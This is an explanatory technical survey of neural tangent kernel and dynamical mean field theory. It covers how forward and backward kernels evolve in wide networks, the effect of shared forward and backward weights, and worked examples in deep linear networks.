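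The NTK combines both trends. For each set of weights, the ratio of the pair's contribution to K to the contribution for a single input equals the correlation of the activations below the weights times the backward kernel G above them. This ratio is 0.500 × 0.349 = 0.175 for the first set of weights, 0.319 for the second, 0.506 for the third and 0.738 for the readout. The average is 0.434, so a small training step on one input changes the output on the other by 43% as much as it changes the output on the trained input. The lowest weights contribute least to this transfer, mostly because G is smallest there.

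Gradient similarity falls quickly even between very similar inputs. For a small angle θ, the correlation is about 1 − θ²/2, while Φ̇ is 1 − θ/π, which is much further from 1. In Cho and Saul's geometric description, the ReLU feature kernel preserves small distances between inputs, whereas the kernel 1 − θ/π makes the squared distance proportional to the displacement instead of to its square. For example, two inputs with a first-layer correlation of 0.99 have Φ̇¹ = 0.955, and in a network of ten hidden layers, their first-layer gradients have a correlation of only about 0.65.

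### Linear and smooth units, and very deep networks

In a linear network, φ′ is always 1, so Φ̇ = σ_w² for every pair of inputs. With the critical variance of 1 and no biases, G equals 1 for all pairs in all layers, because the gradient of a linear network does not depend on the input. The feature kernel does not change with depth either, and the NTK is (L + 1) times the inner product of the inputs, divided by D.

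Smooth units lie between linear units and ReLU. Their slope changes gradually instead of jumping from 0 to 1, so for similar inputs Φ̇ falls below its maximum in proportion to θ², rather than θ as with ReLU. In the almost linear tanh setting from 2017, with a pre-activation variance of 0.025, Φ̇ is still about 0.999 at a correlation of 0.5, compared with 0.667 for ReLU.

Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019) proved in *Mean-field Behaviour of Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Neural Networks* that, for nonlinear units such as ReLU and tanh, the NTK loses its information about which inputs are similar as the depth L grows. Away from the critical line, K(x, x′) converges exponentially fast in L to the same constant for all pairs of different inputs. On the critical line, K grows in proportion to L, and K/L converges to a kernel that also lacks this information, but only at the rate log(L)/L.

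The backward recursion explains the result on the critical line. Lou and colleagues show that in a deep ReLU network the pre-activation correlation of any two inputs approaches 1, with a gap that shrinks like 1/l². The angle is then proportional to 1/l, and Φ̇ˡ is about 1 − 3/l. The product of these factors from layer l to the top is roughly (l/L)³. Halfway up a very deep network G is therefore about 1/8, and a tenth of the way up it is about 1/1,000, however similar the two inputs were. The low layers therefore contribute almost nothing to the NTK, although their activations still distinguish similar pairs from dissimilar ones. The upper layers contribute more, but their activations are nearly the same for every pair. Averaging (l/L)³ over all layers gives 1/4, so K(x, x′) tends to a quarter of K(x, x) for inputs of equal length. The same calculation for tanh, where the gap shrinks like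 1/l, gives Φ̇ˡ ≈ 1 − 2/l, a backward kernel of (l/L)² and a limit of 1/3.

Kernel regression with such a kernel can still fit the training set, because K(x, x) differs from K(x, x′). But a new input has the same kernel value with every training input, so the prediction is the same for all new inputs.

Hayou and colleagues tested this on MNIST with fully connected ReLU networks on the critical line. They compared NTK kernel regression, using 10,000 training images, with ordinary training by gradient descent. Kernel regression reached a test accuracy of 96.6% with 3 layers and 97.0% with 30 layers, while ordinary training reached 97.1% and 97.6%. With 300 layers, kernel regression was no better than guessing, at about 10%, while ordinary training reached 98.1%. In the ordered phase, both methods already failed at 30 layers.

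### Why shared weights give the right kernels at initialization

The recursion assumes the backward weights are independent of the forward weights, although they are the same numbers. *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* (2022) gives one reason this assumption might cause little error. The forward sum for one unit and the backward sum for another share only the weight that connects the two units. However, a layer has N² such pairs, so these small dependencies could add up.

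Yang (2020), in *Tensor Programs II*, gave a condition under which gradient kernel calculations can treat the hidden weights in the backward pass as independent of those in the forward pass. The readout weights must have mean zero, be independent of all other parameters and appear nowhere else in the network. Standard random initialization satisfies this condition.

Yang's proof breaks a network's forward and backward passes into steps that either multiply a vector by a random matrix or its transpose, or apply a function to each unit separately. As the width grows, the entries of every vector in the calculation behave like independent draws of one random variable, and averages over units converge to expected values. Simple rules give these variables step by step, treating a matrix and its transpose as independent if the readout condition holds. The proof assumes that all widths grow together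 and that the activation function and its derivative grow no faster than a polynomial.

A network with two hidden layers shows what happens to the shared weights. Let a be the activations of the first layer and W the weights between the two layers, with variance 1. Let the second layer square its pre-activations, so that φ′(h) = 2h, and let the readout weights w have variance 1. The pre-gradient of unit i in the first layer is then

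zᵢ = (2/N) Σⱼ Σₖ wⱼ Wⱼᵢ Wⱼₖ aₖ.

Here Wⱼᵢ comes from the backward pass and Wⱼₖ from the forward pass. When k ≠ i, the two weights are different and independent. When k = i, they are the same weight, and the terms add up to

2aᵢ × (1/N) Σⱼ wⱼ Wⱼᵢ².

Each square is multiplied by a readout weight wⱼ, which is positive or negative at random and independent of everything else, so the sum has mean zero even though the squares are all positive. In any one wide network, the sum of these N terms divided by N is of order 1/√N, which vanishes as the width grows.

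Yang's counterexample replaces the random readout weights wⱼ with ones, so the output is the average of the second layer's activations and the terms no longer cancel. Because the average of Wⱼᵢ² is 1, the shared term tends to 2aᵢ. Yang sets the input to zero and the first layer's biases to one, so every aᵢ equals 1. The independence assumption predicts that the entries of z have mean 0 and variance 4, but their true mean is 2.

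*Tensor Programs III* (Yang, 2020) gives a way to calculate the size of the error in G. Multiplying a vector by a random matrix and then by that matrix's transpose, suitably scaled, gives the original vector plus independent Gaussian noise. In the counterexample, the entries of z therefore have mean 2 and variance 4, so their average square is 2² + 4 = 8. Because the first layer is linear, G(x, x) is also 8, twice the value the assumption predicts. Weight sharing doubled the gradients in the linear network of Huang, Xu and colleagues for a similar reason.

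The theorem applies to most common architectures, including recurrent networks, which use the same weight matrix at every time step. Yang checked the computed kernels against random networks with 64 to 8,192 units per layer, and the gap narrowed as the width grew. In a test reported in 2019, the theory's predicted curves for gradient sizes in a recurrent network of 1,000 units overlapped the measured averages.

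*Tensor Programs III* contains a second proof, based on a result about random matrices. In a wide random network, the weight matrices become independent of the activation slopes in the sense needed to calculate the singular values of their products. This also justifies Pennington and colleagues' earlier calculations of the Jacobian's singular values.

Yang's limits hold for a fixed depth as the width goes to infinity, and an error bound that holds at every depth followed in 2025. *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* shows that if depth and width grow in proportion, the assumption still gives the correct average for the growth of the squared gradient, but the wrong average for the product of this growth and the growth of the squared activations. The NTK is built from such products of backward and forward quantities.

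### A backward kernel that does not depend on the targets

These proofs concern random weights, and Yang makes no claim about trained ones. No such claim is needed in the lazy regime, because Φ, Φ̇ and G keep their initial values throughout training. But the recursion does not use the training targets. In the three-layer ReLU network, two photographs with a first-layer correlation of 0.5 have G¹ = 0.349 both before and after training, whether they show the same kind of animal or different ones. Such a backward kernel affects how quickly a network learns and how it generalizes, but it cannot explain how the network comes to represent members of one class alike. Huang and Deng describe dynamical mean field theory as a way to overcome this limitation, since it tracks the kernels as they change.

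Kernel regression with the initial NTK learned nothing useful for the 300-layer networks, while ordinary training reached 98% accuracy. Ordinary training must therefore have depended on changes that the fixed kernel leaves out.

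## Equations for backward kernels that change during training, 2021 to 2022

To explain what ordinary training gains over a fixed kernel, a theory needs an infinite-width limit in which Φ and G change. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, worked out which ways of scaling a network have such a limit and how to compute it. In 2022, Bordelon and Pehlevan derived the same limit using dynamical mean field theory (DMFT), which replaces a very wide network with one typical unit per layer. They expressed the limit as a set of equations for the kernels. They note in the 2023 journal version of their paper that theorists had previously calculated the forward and backward kernels only at initialization and relied on measurements for the rest of training.

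### Keeping feature learning at infinite width

For Yang and Hu, a scaling specifies how the constant factor in front of each weight matrix, the size of the initial weights, and the learning rate depend on the width N. They let N grow while keeping the number of training steps fixed, and consider only scalings for which the activations and outputs stay finite and the output changes during training. For tanh and a smooth version of ReLU, they proved that under every such scaling, either the top layer's activations change by an amount of order one or the network learns like a kernel method with a fixed kernel, but not both.

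The default initialization in common software, which gives readout weights a typical size of 1/√N, leads to a fixed kernel. In a linear network, a gradient descent step with learning rate η on the matrix between the two hidden layers moves each pre-activation in the upper layer by order η√N, in proportion to its readout weight. The readout adds up N of these aligned changes, so the output moves by order ηN. To keep the output finite, η must shrink like 1/N, and each pre-activation then moves by only order 1/√N.

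Yang and Hu's remedy is to divide the output by a further √N, so that a learning rate of order one changes both the output and the pre-activations by order one. This corresponds to keeping γ₀ fixed. The first layer also needs a larger gradient, because its pre-activations would otherwise hardly move. Yang and Hu call the result the maximal update parametrization, or μP. It is the only stable scaling in their family in which every weight matrix contributes a change of order one.

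In a test of ReLU networks on CIFAR-10, the largest usable learning rate fell as 1/N under the standard scaling but stayed constant under μP. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023) describes μP in terms of how much each weight matrix and each update can stretch a vector. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the infinite-width limit to adaptive optimizers such as Adam.

Yang and Hu also computed the μP limit for Word2Vec, a method that learns a vector for each word from text. The infinitely wide network solved word analogies better than finite ones, which approached its performance as their width grew. It also separated the vectors of US cities from those of US states, whereas in the NTK limit the vectors were essentially random. These calculations used linear networks with one hidden layer, which have no matrix between hidden layers, so the results do not test the theory's treatment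 of a matrix and its transpose.

Making the initial hidden weights so small that they hardly matter is not a simple way around that difficulty. In *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit*, Hajjar, Chizat and Giraud (2021) studied weights with a typical size of 1/N instead of 1/√N. They proved that with four or more layers of weights and constant learning rates, the output either never changes or explodes as the width grows. A very large first step can start the learning. A deep network with ordinary random initialization therefore needs large random matrices between its hidden layers, and backpropagation uses their transposes.

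### The extra term from W and Wᵀ

At initialization, the random signs of the readout weights cancel the effect of using the same matrix in the forward and backward passes, but they no longer do so after a single training step.

Let W be the initial matrix between layers l and l + 1, with entries of variance 1. Take a step of length η on an input x′ with error Δ. The pre-activations of layer l for an input x change by γ₀ηΔΦˡ⁻¹(x, x′)gˡ(x′), leaving aside changes in the layers further down. Because g is φ′(h)·z, the activation of unit i changes by about cᵢzᵢ, where

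cᵢ = γ₀ηΔ Φˡ⁻¹(x, x′) φ′(hᵢ(x)) φ′(hᵢ(x′)).

The pre-gradient zᵢ is itself a sum of weights times gradients from the layer above. In the next forward pass, the initial weights multiply the change in the activations, and unit j of layer l + 1 receives

(1/√N) Σᵢ Wⱼᵢ cᵢ zᵢ = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ Wⱼᵢ Wₖᵢ cᵢ gₖ.

The terms with k ≠ j contain two independent weights and add up to something like Gaussian noise. The terms with k = j contain the square of one weight and add up to gⱼ times the average of cᵢWⱼᵢ². The squares average to 1. With ReLU or tanh, φ′ is never negative, so all the cᵢ have the same sign and nothing cancels. Each unit therefore receives an additional push along its own gradient, of size

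γ₀ηΔ Φˡ⁻¹(x, x′) Φ̇ˡ(x, x′) gⱼ.

A network with independent backward weights would have only the noise. Yang and Hu stress that a calculation with a random matrix in the middle of the network must keep track of the correlation between W and Wᵀ. Their method tracks it by applying the rules of Tensor Programs to every operation of every training step. According to Bordelon and Pehlevan, the computation needed for this exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of steps.

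### Separating the initial weights from the learned ones

Bordelon and Pehlevan begin by writing each weight matrix as its initial value plus everything that gradient descent has added:

Wˡ(t) = Wˡ(0) + (γ₀/√N) ∫₀ᵗ ds Σ Δ(x′, s) gˡ⁺¹(x′, s) φ(hˡ(x′, s))ᵀ,

where the sum runs over the training inputs x′. When this matrix acts on the current activations, the learned part produces an inner product between activations at time t and activations at an earlier time s. The kernels therefore need two times as well as two inputs: Φˡ(x, x′; t, s) compares the activations for x at time t with those for x′ at time s, and G does the same for gradients. The two passes become

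hˡ(x, t) = χˡ(x, t) + γ₀ ∫₀ᵗ ds Σ Δ(x′, s) Φˡ⁻¹(x, x′; t, s) gˡ(x′, s),

zˡ(x, t) = ξˡ(x, t) + γ₀ ∫₀ᵗ ds Σ Δ(x′, s) Gˡ⁺¹(x, x′; t, s) φ(hˡ(x′, s)).

Here χ is the initial weights applied to the current activations of the layer below, and ξ is the transpose of those weights applied to the current gradients from the layer above. These equations are exact at any width. The terms χ and ξ are difficult to analyze because the activations and gradients at time t depend on the initial weights.

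### Averaging over the initial weights

To find the joint distribution of χ and ξ, Bordelon and Pehlevan average over all possible initial weights. They introduce an auxiliary variable p for each entry of χ and q for each entry of ξ, as one does when describing a distribution by its Fourier transform. For a single input and a single time, the weight Wᵢⱼ then appears in an exponent, multiplied by pᵢφⱼ + gᵢqⱼ, where φⱼ is the activation of unit j below and gᵢ is the gradient of unit i above. Averaging over a Gaussian weight turns the exponent into minus the square of this factor, divided by 2N:

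(pᵢφⱼ + gᵢqⱼ)² = pᵢ²φⱼ² + gᵢ²qⱼ² + 2pᵢgᵢφⱼqⱼ.

After the sum over units, the first term contains the average squared activation, an entry of Φ, and gives χ a Gaussian part u whose covariance is the feature kernel of the layer below. The second term contains the average squared gradient and gives ξ a Gaussian part r whose covariance is the backward kernel of the layer above. The cross term couples the forward and backward passes. It would be absent if the backward pass used an independent matrix, because the first two terms would then come from separate averages.

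The remaining integral is over possible values of the kernels, and its integrand has the form exp(N·S). As the width N grows, the values at which S is stationary dominate the integral. In the infinite-width limit, the kernels no longer vary from one random initialization to another, and the units of a layer become independent draws from one distribution. At finite width, the kernels fluctuate by amounts of order 1/√N.

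### The equations for h and z

The cross term adds to χ a multiple of the layer's own past gradients, and to ξ a multiple of its own activations. With these additions, a typical unit of layer l obeys

hˡ(x, t) = uˡ(x, t) + γ₀ ∫₀ᵗ ds Σ [Aˡ⁻¹(x, x′; t, s) + Δ(x′, s) Φˡ⁻¹(x, x′; t, s)] gˡ(x′, s),

zˡ(x, t) = rˡ(x, t) + γ₀ ∫₀ᵗ ds Σ [Bˡ(x, x′; t, s) + Δ(x′, s) Gˡ⁺¹(x, x′; t, s)] φ(hˡ(x′, s)),

with gˡ = φ′(hˡ)zˡ. All of these symbols now stand for single numbers instead of vectors. The Gaussian inputs u and r are independent of each other, with covariances Φˡ⁻¹ and Gˡ⁺¹. The kernels are averages over the resulting distribution of units:

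Φˡ(x, x′; t, s) = ⟨φ(hˡ(x, t)) φ(hˡ(x′, s))⟩,  Gˡ(x, x′; t, s) = ⟨gˡ(x, t) gˡ(x′, s)⟩.

The functions A and B are the response functions. Each equation has three parts.

| Origin | In the pre-activation h | In the pre-gradient z |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights, as if the two passes were independent | u, with covariance Φ from below | r, with covariance G from above |
| Weights learned so far | past gradients, weighted by ΔΦ | past activations, weighted by ΔG |
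| Initial weights shared by the two passes | past gradients, weighted by A | activations, weighted by B |

The response functions are averages of derivatives:

Aˡ(x, x′; t, s) = (1/γ₀) ⟨∂φ(hˡ(x, t))/∂rˡ(x′, s)⟩,  Bˡ(x, x′; t, s) = (1/γ₀) ⟨∂gˡ⁺¹(x, t)/∂uˡ⁺¹(x′, s)⟩.

A measures how much a layer's activations at time t would change in response to a small change in the backward signal it received at an earlier time s. B measures how much the gradients of the layer above depend on the forward signal that layer received. The derivatives come from Stein's lemma, by which the correlation between a Gaussian input and any smooth function of it equals the input's covariance times the function's average derivative.

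At the ends of the network, the response functions A⁰ and Bᴸ are zero because the input does not depend on any gradient and the readout gradient is always 1. These are the only response functions in a network with one hidden layer, so gradient independence is exact throughout its training. The assumption can fail only when at least one matrix connects two hidden layers.

### What the response functions contribute

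Early in training, or for small γ₀, the equations give A directly. Differentiating the equation for h with respect to r, and keeping only the largest term, gives

Aˡ ≈ Φ̇ˡ (Aˡ⁻¹ + ΔΦˡ⁻¹).

For l = 1, this is the extra term found above. Adding ΔΦˡ to both sides gives Jacot and colleagues' recursion for the NTK. The sum Aˡ + ΔΦˡ is therefore the error Δ times the NTK of a network that ends after l hidden layers.

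During training, a layer's pre-activations move because all the weights below it change. The term with Φ covers the weights directly below the layer, and the term with A covers the weights further down, whose effect reaches the layer through the initial matrices. In a linear network with weight variance 1, every set of weights initially contributes equally. The top layer of a network with five hidden layers has five sets of weights below it, so A accounts for four fifths of that layer's initial movement along its own gradients. Assuming gradient independence sets A and B to zero and removes this share.

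### How each kernel shapes the other

Training targets enter the equations through the error Δ, which multiplies both kernels. The first training step shows how they come to influence the features. Write h(x) for the first hidden layer's pre-activation and take one step of length η. The inner product of the pre-activations for inputs x and x̃, divided by N, gains

(γ₀η)² Σ Σ Φ⁰(x, x′) Δ(x′) G¹(x′, x″) Δ(x″) Φ⁰(x″, x̃),

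where the sums run over the training inputs x′ and x″. The backward kernel thus stands in the middle of the expression for the new features.

In a simple example, two training inputs are orthogonal, with Φ⁰ equal to 0 between them and 1 for each with itself. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, weights of variance 1, and an output that starts at zero. A quarter of the units are active on both inputs, so G is 0.25 between them and 0.5 for each with itself. If both targets are 1, both errors are 1, and a step with γ₀η = 1 raises the inner product of the pre-activations from 0 to 0.25 and their variance from 1 to 1.5, so their correlation becomes 0.17. If the targets are 1 and −1, the correlation becomes −0.17. The step makes inputs more alike if their targets match and less alike if their targets are opposite, by an amount proportional to G between them. If no unit were active on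 both inputs, G between them would be zero, and the step would leave the correlation at zero for any targets.

The influence in the other direction has the same form. The learned weights add to the inner products of the pre-gradients of layer l a term

(γ₀η)² Σ Σ Gˡ⁺¹(x, x′) Δ(x′) Φˡ(x′, x″) Δ(x″) Gˡ⁺¹(x″, x̃),

in which the feature kernel stands between two copies of the backward kernel above. Over many steps, larger entries of Φ between inputs of one class produce more similar gradients for them, and these in turn produce more similar features.

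### The activation function and the shape of the distribution

The slope φ′ controls how much each unit learns. A unit's pre-activation moves in proportion to g = φ′(h)z, so a ReLU unit that is inactive on a training input learns nothing directly from that input, and a tanh unit learns less as it saturates. The slope also appears in A, as the factor Φ̇ in the approximation above.

B depends on the second derivative φ″ because the gradient g contains φ′(h). Differentiating g with respect to the forward signal u gives φ″(h)z, so one part of B is the average of φ″(h)z over units. In Yang's counterexample from 2020, φ″ is 2 and every readout weight is 1, so the average is 2, which is the factor in the extra term 2aᵢ. With random readout weights, the average starts at zero, but h and z become correlated during training and the average generally moves away from zero. In a linear network, φ″ is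 zero, so this part of B is zero. Bordelon and Pehlevan assume that φ has two derivatives, although they also apply the theory to ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero.

The same product φ′(h)z explains why pre-activations stop being Gaussian during training. At initialization h equals u, which is Gaussian, but later it also contains r multiplied by a slope that depends on h, and this product is not Gaussian. In a one-hidden-layer ReLU network of width 2,000, the trained pre-activations stayed nearly Gaussian for small γ₀. For large γ₀ their distribution became asymmetric with heavy tails, as the theory predicted. The kernels alone do not determine such a distribution, so computing the averages that define Φ and G requires solving the equations for h and z. In linear networks, however, the units stay Gaussian and the equations can be written in terms of the kernels alone.

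Setting γ₀ = 0 removes everything except u and r. Then h = u and z = r, and the two are independent. The input kernel Φ⁰ does not change with time, so neither does the covariance of u in the first layer, nor any kernel above it. The backward kernel becomes

Gˡ = ⟨φ′(u(x)) φ′(u(x′))⟩ ⟨r(x) r(x′)⟩ = Φ̇ˡ Gˡ⁺¹,

which is the fixed recursion of the lazy regime. For small γ₀, the first corrections to Φ and G are proportional to γ₀². Relative to its initial value, the NTK changes by an amount of order γ₀²L, so deeper networks leave the lazy regime at smaller values of γ₀.

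Weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights during training, gives different results in the two regimes. In the lazy limit, it eventually drives the kernel and the output of a ReLU network to zero. Bordelon and Pehlevan found that with γ₀ > 0 the network can settle at a nonzero solution instead. Its final output is again a kernel regression,

f(x) = K(x, X) [K(X, X) + λκI]⁻¹ y,

where λ is the strength of the decay, I is the identity matrix and κ is the power by which the output grows when all weights grow together. This has the form of the fixed-kernel formula with an added penalty, but K is now the NTK at the end of training, which depends on the targets.

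### Solving the equations

The kernels determine the distribution of h and z, and that distribution determines the kernels. Bordelon and Pehlevan solve this circular problem by alternating between the two:

1. Guess all the kernels and response functions over the whole of training.
2. Compute the NTK from Φ and G, and from it the outputs and errors at every time step.
3. For each layer, draw many random samples of u and r with the current covariances, and solve the equations for h and z for each sample.
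4. Average over the samples to obtain new estimates of Φ, G, A and B.
5. Move the old kernels part of the way toward the new ones, and repeat from step 2 until they stop changing.

In their deep networks, each round replaced 60% of the old estimate. A network with three hidden layers usually needed about 15 rounds.

Solving the equations takes a lot of computation because each kernel has an entry for every pair of inputs at every pair of times. For P inputs and T time steps, each kernel is a PT × PT matrix.

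| Method | Memory for kernels | Time for kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Training a network of width N | N² | PN²T |
| Fixed NTK | P² | P² |
| First correction in γ₀ | P⁴T | P⁴T |
| Full theory | P²T² | P³T³ |

With 10 inputs and 100 steps, the matrices have 1,000 rows, which an ordinary computer handles easily. With 1,000 inputs they have 100,000 rows, and the calculation takes a million times as long. The full theory takes less computation than training an actual network only if the width is much larger than PT, the number of rows, so its main use is explaining small experiments. Bordelon and Pehlevan point to a modified gradient descent, which projects each update, as a way to compute an infinite-width feature-learning limit on all of CIFAR-10.

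### Comparison with trained networks

The most detailed test used a tanh network with three hidden layers of 2,500 units, trained on 10 CIFAR-10 images with a squared loss. The theory matched the loss curves for several values of γ₀, the distribution of the pre-activations before and after training, and the kernels Φ and G across time. Bordelon and Pehlevan then varied the width at fixed γ₀ and measured the cosine similarity between predicted and observed kernels, with 10 random initializations per width. Agreement became nearly perfect at about 500 units. In narrower networks, the errors in Φ were largest in the upper layers and the errors in G were largest in the lower layers, because random deviations accumulate up the network in the forward pass and down it in the backward pass.

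In a similar tanh network trained on synthetic data, both kernels developed blocks corresponding to the classes. Inputs of the same class came to have similar gradients and activations.

To compare approximations, Bordelon and Pehlevan trained a linear network with five hidden layers of 1,000 units on 100 inputs at γ₀ = 1. They calculated its loss and feature kernels with the full theory, the fixed NTK, the gradient independence assumption, and the first correction in γ₀. All four methods agree at γ₀ = 0. Only the full theory matched the network at γ₀ = 1 and stayed accurate over a wide range of γ₀.

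Unlike the fixed NTK, gradient independence allows the kernels to change, but at γ₀ = 1.5 it predicted too little change in the feature kernels of the five-layer network. Dropping the contribution of A would be expected to cause an error in this direction. Using a linear network also isolates the effect of shared weights, because φ′ is constant and the error therefore cannot come from a poor approximation of the activation function.

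For convolutional networks, Bordelon and Pehlevan tested the simpler prediction that training depends on γ and N only through γ₀ if the network is wide enough. They trained ReLU networks with four hidden layers and a width of either 250 or 500 channels on two classes of CIFAR-10. At equal γ₀, the two widths gave nearly the same test loss, test error and top-layer feature kernel throughout training. With larger γ₀, the kernel aligned with the targets faster and the loss fell faster.

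A network with six hidden layers gave similar results, though width had more effect on the kernels of its deeper layers. Its final test accuracy hardly depended on γ₀, so faster feature learning brought no clear gain on this task. These experiments support treating γ₀ as the controlling quantity over a twofold range of widths. Bordelon and Pehlevan did not solve the equations for these networks, so the experiments do not test them.

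### Limits of the theory and later proofs

Bordelon and Pehlevan's derivation relies on the physicists' treatment of the integral over kernels, so it is not a rigorous proof. It also keeps the number of inputs P and the training time T fixed while the width N goes to infinity. The equations may fail if P grows in proportion to N, or T in proportion to log N. This restriction matters because practical networks often have far more training examples than units per layer.

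The limit has firmer support than the derivation. Bordelon and Pehlevan showed that the discrete-time version of their equations at γ₀ = 1 describes the same random process as Yang and Hu's limit, which has a proof. That proof covers networks of fixed depth trained for a fixed number of steps, under mild conditions on the activation function and the loss, but it does not give the width needed for a given accuracy.

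Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, proved such an error bound for residual networks with two weight matrices per block, in a limit where depth also grows. One part of the error shrinks like 1/√D, where D is the length of the vector passed from block to block. Measured errors after 15 training steps followed the predicted rate. The proof uses the cavity method, which finds the behavior of one unit from how the rest of the system responds when that unit is added. The constants in the bound grow faster than exponentially with the number of training steps and samples, so the bound guarantees little for long training on large datasets. Chaintron and colleagues believe a more careful argument could improve the constants.

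Other proofs concern different limits. *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory* (2026) lets the number of samples and the dimension grow together, so P need not be fixed in its setting. *A Gaussian Comparison Theorem for Training Dynamics in Machine Learning* (2026) proves convergence to a dynamical mean field description by comparing training with a simpler Gaussian process. Huang and Deng's review still names finite width and finite data as the main frontier for such theories.

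### Training on a second task

Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, extended the equations to a network that trains on one task and then on another. The sums over past gradients and activations run over both training periods, with a separate feature-learning strength for each. In a network with one hidden layer, the first task affects the second only through the values of h and z at the switch. In deeper networks, training on the second task also depends on the earlier course of training, which makes the equations much harder to solve.

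To find out when pretraining helps, Lauditi and colleagues studied linear networks whose features were frozen after the first task. With unlimited data, pretraining strengthens the feature kernel only in the direction of the first task's target function. When the second task has half as many examples as input dimensions, its test loss without pretraining is 0.5. If pretraining triples the kernel's strength in that direction, the loss falls to 0.125 when the two tasks are identical, but only to about 0.41 when the alignment between their target functions is 0.5. In this setting, pretraining never increases the loss.

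Pretraining on limited data can hurt performance on a new task because the features fit accidental patterns in the first training set. Strong feature learning makes the damage worse. Lauditi and colleagues found the same pattern in nonlinear networks and on image datasets. Strong feature learning in pretraining helped when data for the first task were plentiful and could hurt when they were scarce. When they were scarce, letting the features change again on the new task often worked better than keeping them frozen.

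## Linear networks worked out in full, 2022 to 2026

A network with the activation function φ(h) = h can represent only linear functions of its input, whatever its depth. Its training is still nonlinear, because the output is a product of weight matrices that all change at once. The gradients equal the pre-gradients and do not depend on the input, so the backward kernel of a layer has the same value G for every pair of inputs. These simplifications make it possible to calculate how much the two kernels grow over training and how much of that growth comes from using the same weights in both passes.

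### One hidden layer and uncorrelated inputs

In 2022, Bordelon and Pehlevan solved the case of one hidden layer and uncorrelated inputs, for which Φ⁰ is 1 for each training input with itself and 0 for any two different ones. Write the training targets as a vector of length y. The outputs on the training inputs start at zero and grow only along this vector, so a single number f describes them, and the remaining error is Δ = y − f. Let h_y be the sum of the training inputs' pre-activation vectors, each multiplied by its target and divided by y. The gradient vector of the hidden layer is the readout vector w, so gradient descent gives

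dh_y/dt = γ₀Δw,  dw/dt = γ₀Δh_y.

The feature kernel along the target is Φ_y = h_yᵀh_y/N, the backward kernel is G = wᵀw/N, and the output is f = h_yᵀw/(γ₀N). By the product rule, Φ_y and G both grow at the rate 2γ₀²Δf. Their difference is therefore conserved, and since both start at 1, they stay equal.

The output grows at the rate (Φ_y + G)Δ = 2GΔ. It follows that G² and γ₀²f² both grow at the rate 4γ₀²GΔf, so G² − γ₀²f² keeps its initial value of 1. This gives

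Φ_y = G = √(1 + γ₀²(y − Δ)²).

If γ₀ = y = 1, both kernels grow from 1 to √2 by the end of training. In the lazy limit γ₀ = 0, both stay at 1.

The feature kernel Φ changes only along the target, while the backward kernel G is the same for all inputs. The NTK here is Φ + GΦ⁰. For γ₀ = y = 1, it rises from 2 to 2.83 along the target and from 2 to 2.41 in every other direction. The growth of G speeds up the learning of all functions equally, so the additional increase along the target comes only from Φ. In a nonlinear network, the growth of G can also speed up the learning of some functions more than others, because φ′(h) depends on the input.

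Inserting the solution into the equation for the error gives

dΔ/dt = −2√(1 + γ₀²(y − Δ)²) Δ.

In the lazy limit, the error decays as e^(−2t). For large γ₀, the output follows an S-shaped curve because learning speeds up only after the kernels have grown. Despite the slow start, larger γ₀ always means faster learning in this model. With y = 1, the output reaches 90% of the target at time 1.15 in the lazy limit, 0.97 for γ₀ = 1 and 0.25 for γ₀ = 10.

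Gradient independence is exact here, as in any network with one hidden layer, but the forward and backward signals of a unit become correlated through the learned weights. The cosine of the angle between h_y and w is γ₀f/√(1 + γ₀²f²). For γ₀ = y = 1, it rises from 0 to 0.71 as f grows from 0 to 1.

### One gradient step in a deep network

For their one-step calculation in deep linear networks, Bhandarkar and Hanin set γ₀ = 1 and averaged the squared loss over n training inputs. At infinite width, every feature kernel starts equal to the input kernel Φ⁰, every backward kernel starts at 1, and the output starts at zero, so the initial errors are the targets themselves. After a step of length η, the feature kernel of layer ℓ is

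Φˡ(x, x′) = Φ⁰(x, x′) + dₗ a(x)a(x′),  dₗ = ℓ(ℓ + 1)(2ℓ + 1)/6,

where a(x) = (η/n) Σ y(x″)Φ⁰(x, x″) sums over the training inputs x″. The number a(x) is large when x resembles training inputs with large positive targets. The strength dₗ of the new term is 1, 5, 14 and 30 in the first four layers.

These numbers follow from the rule for multiplying a vector by a random matrix and its transpose. In the first layer, the step adds a(x)g¹ to the pre-activations. Since the entries of g¹ have an average square of 1, the strength there is 1. The second layer changes for two reasons:

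- The weights W between the two layers have changed, which adds a(x)g².
- The initial weights pass on the change in the first layer, which adds a(x)Wg¹/√N. Backpropagation computed g¹ as Wᵀg²/√N, so this contribution is a(x)WWᵀg²/N. By the rule, it equals a(x) times g² plus independent noise of variance 1.

The parts along g² add up to 2g², and the average square of the total is 2² + 1 = 5. In the third layer, the initial weights turn 2g² plus noise into 2g³ plus noise of variance 5. The change in the weights just below adds another g³, so the average square becomes 3² + 5 = 14. Each layer adds the next square number, so the average square in layer ℓ is the sum of the first ℓ squares, ℓ(ℓ + 1)(2ℓ + 1)/6.

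We can repeat this calculation with a backward pass that uses an independent copy of the initial weights, a comparison that Bhandarkar and Hanin's paper does not make. The product WWᵀ no longer appears, so the initial weights turn the change in the first layer into pure noise of variance 1. The second layer then has strength 1² + 1 = 2, the third has 1² + 2 = 3, and layer ℓ has strength ℓ.

The same reasoning applies to the backward pass, where changes accumulate from the top layer down. In a network with L hidden layers, the backward kernel of layer ℓ grows by a multiple of (η/n)² Σ Σ y(x)Φ⁰(x, x′)y(x′). The table gives the strengths of the new terms for L = 4.

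| Hidden layer | Feature kernel, shared weights | Feature kernel, independent weights | Backward kernel, shared weights | Backward kernel, independent weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 14 | 3 |
| 3 | 14 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 30 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Features therefore change most near the output, and gradients change most near the input. Sharing the weights multiplies the strength by 7.5 in the fourth layer and by 38.5 in the tenth, where it rises from 10 to 385. The gradient independence assumption gives the exact kernels at initialization, but after the first step it already underestimates the strength by these factors. It still predicts the correct form of the new term, because the noise multiplies the same a(x) as the aligned part.

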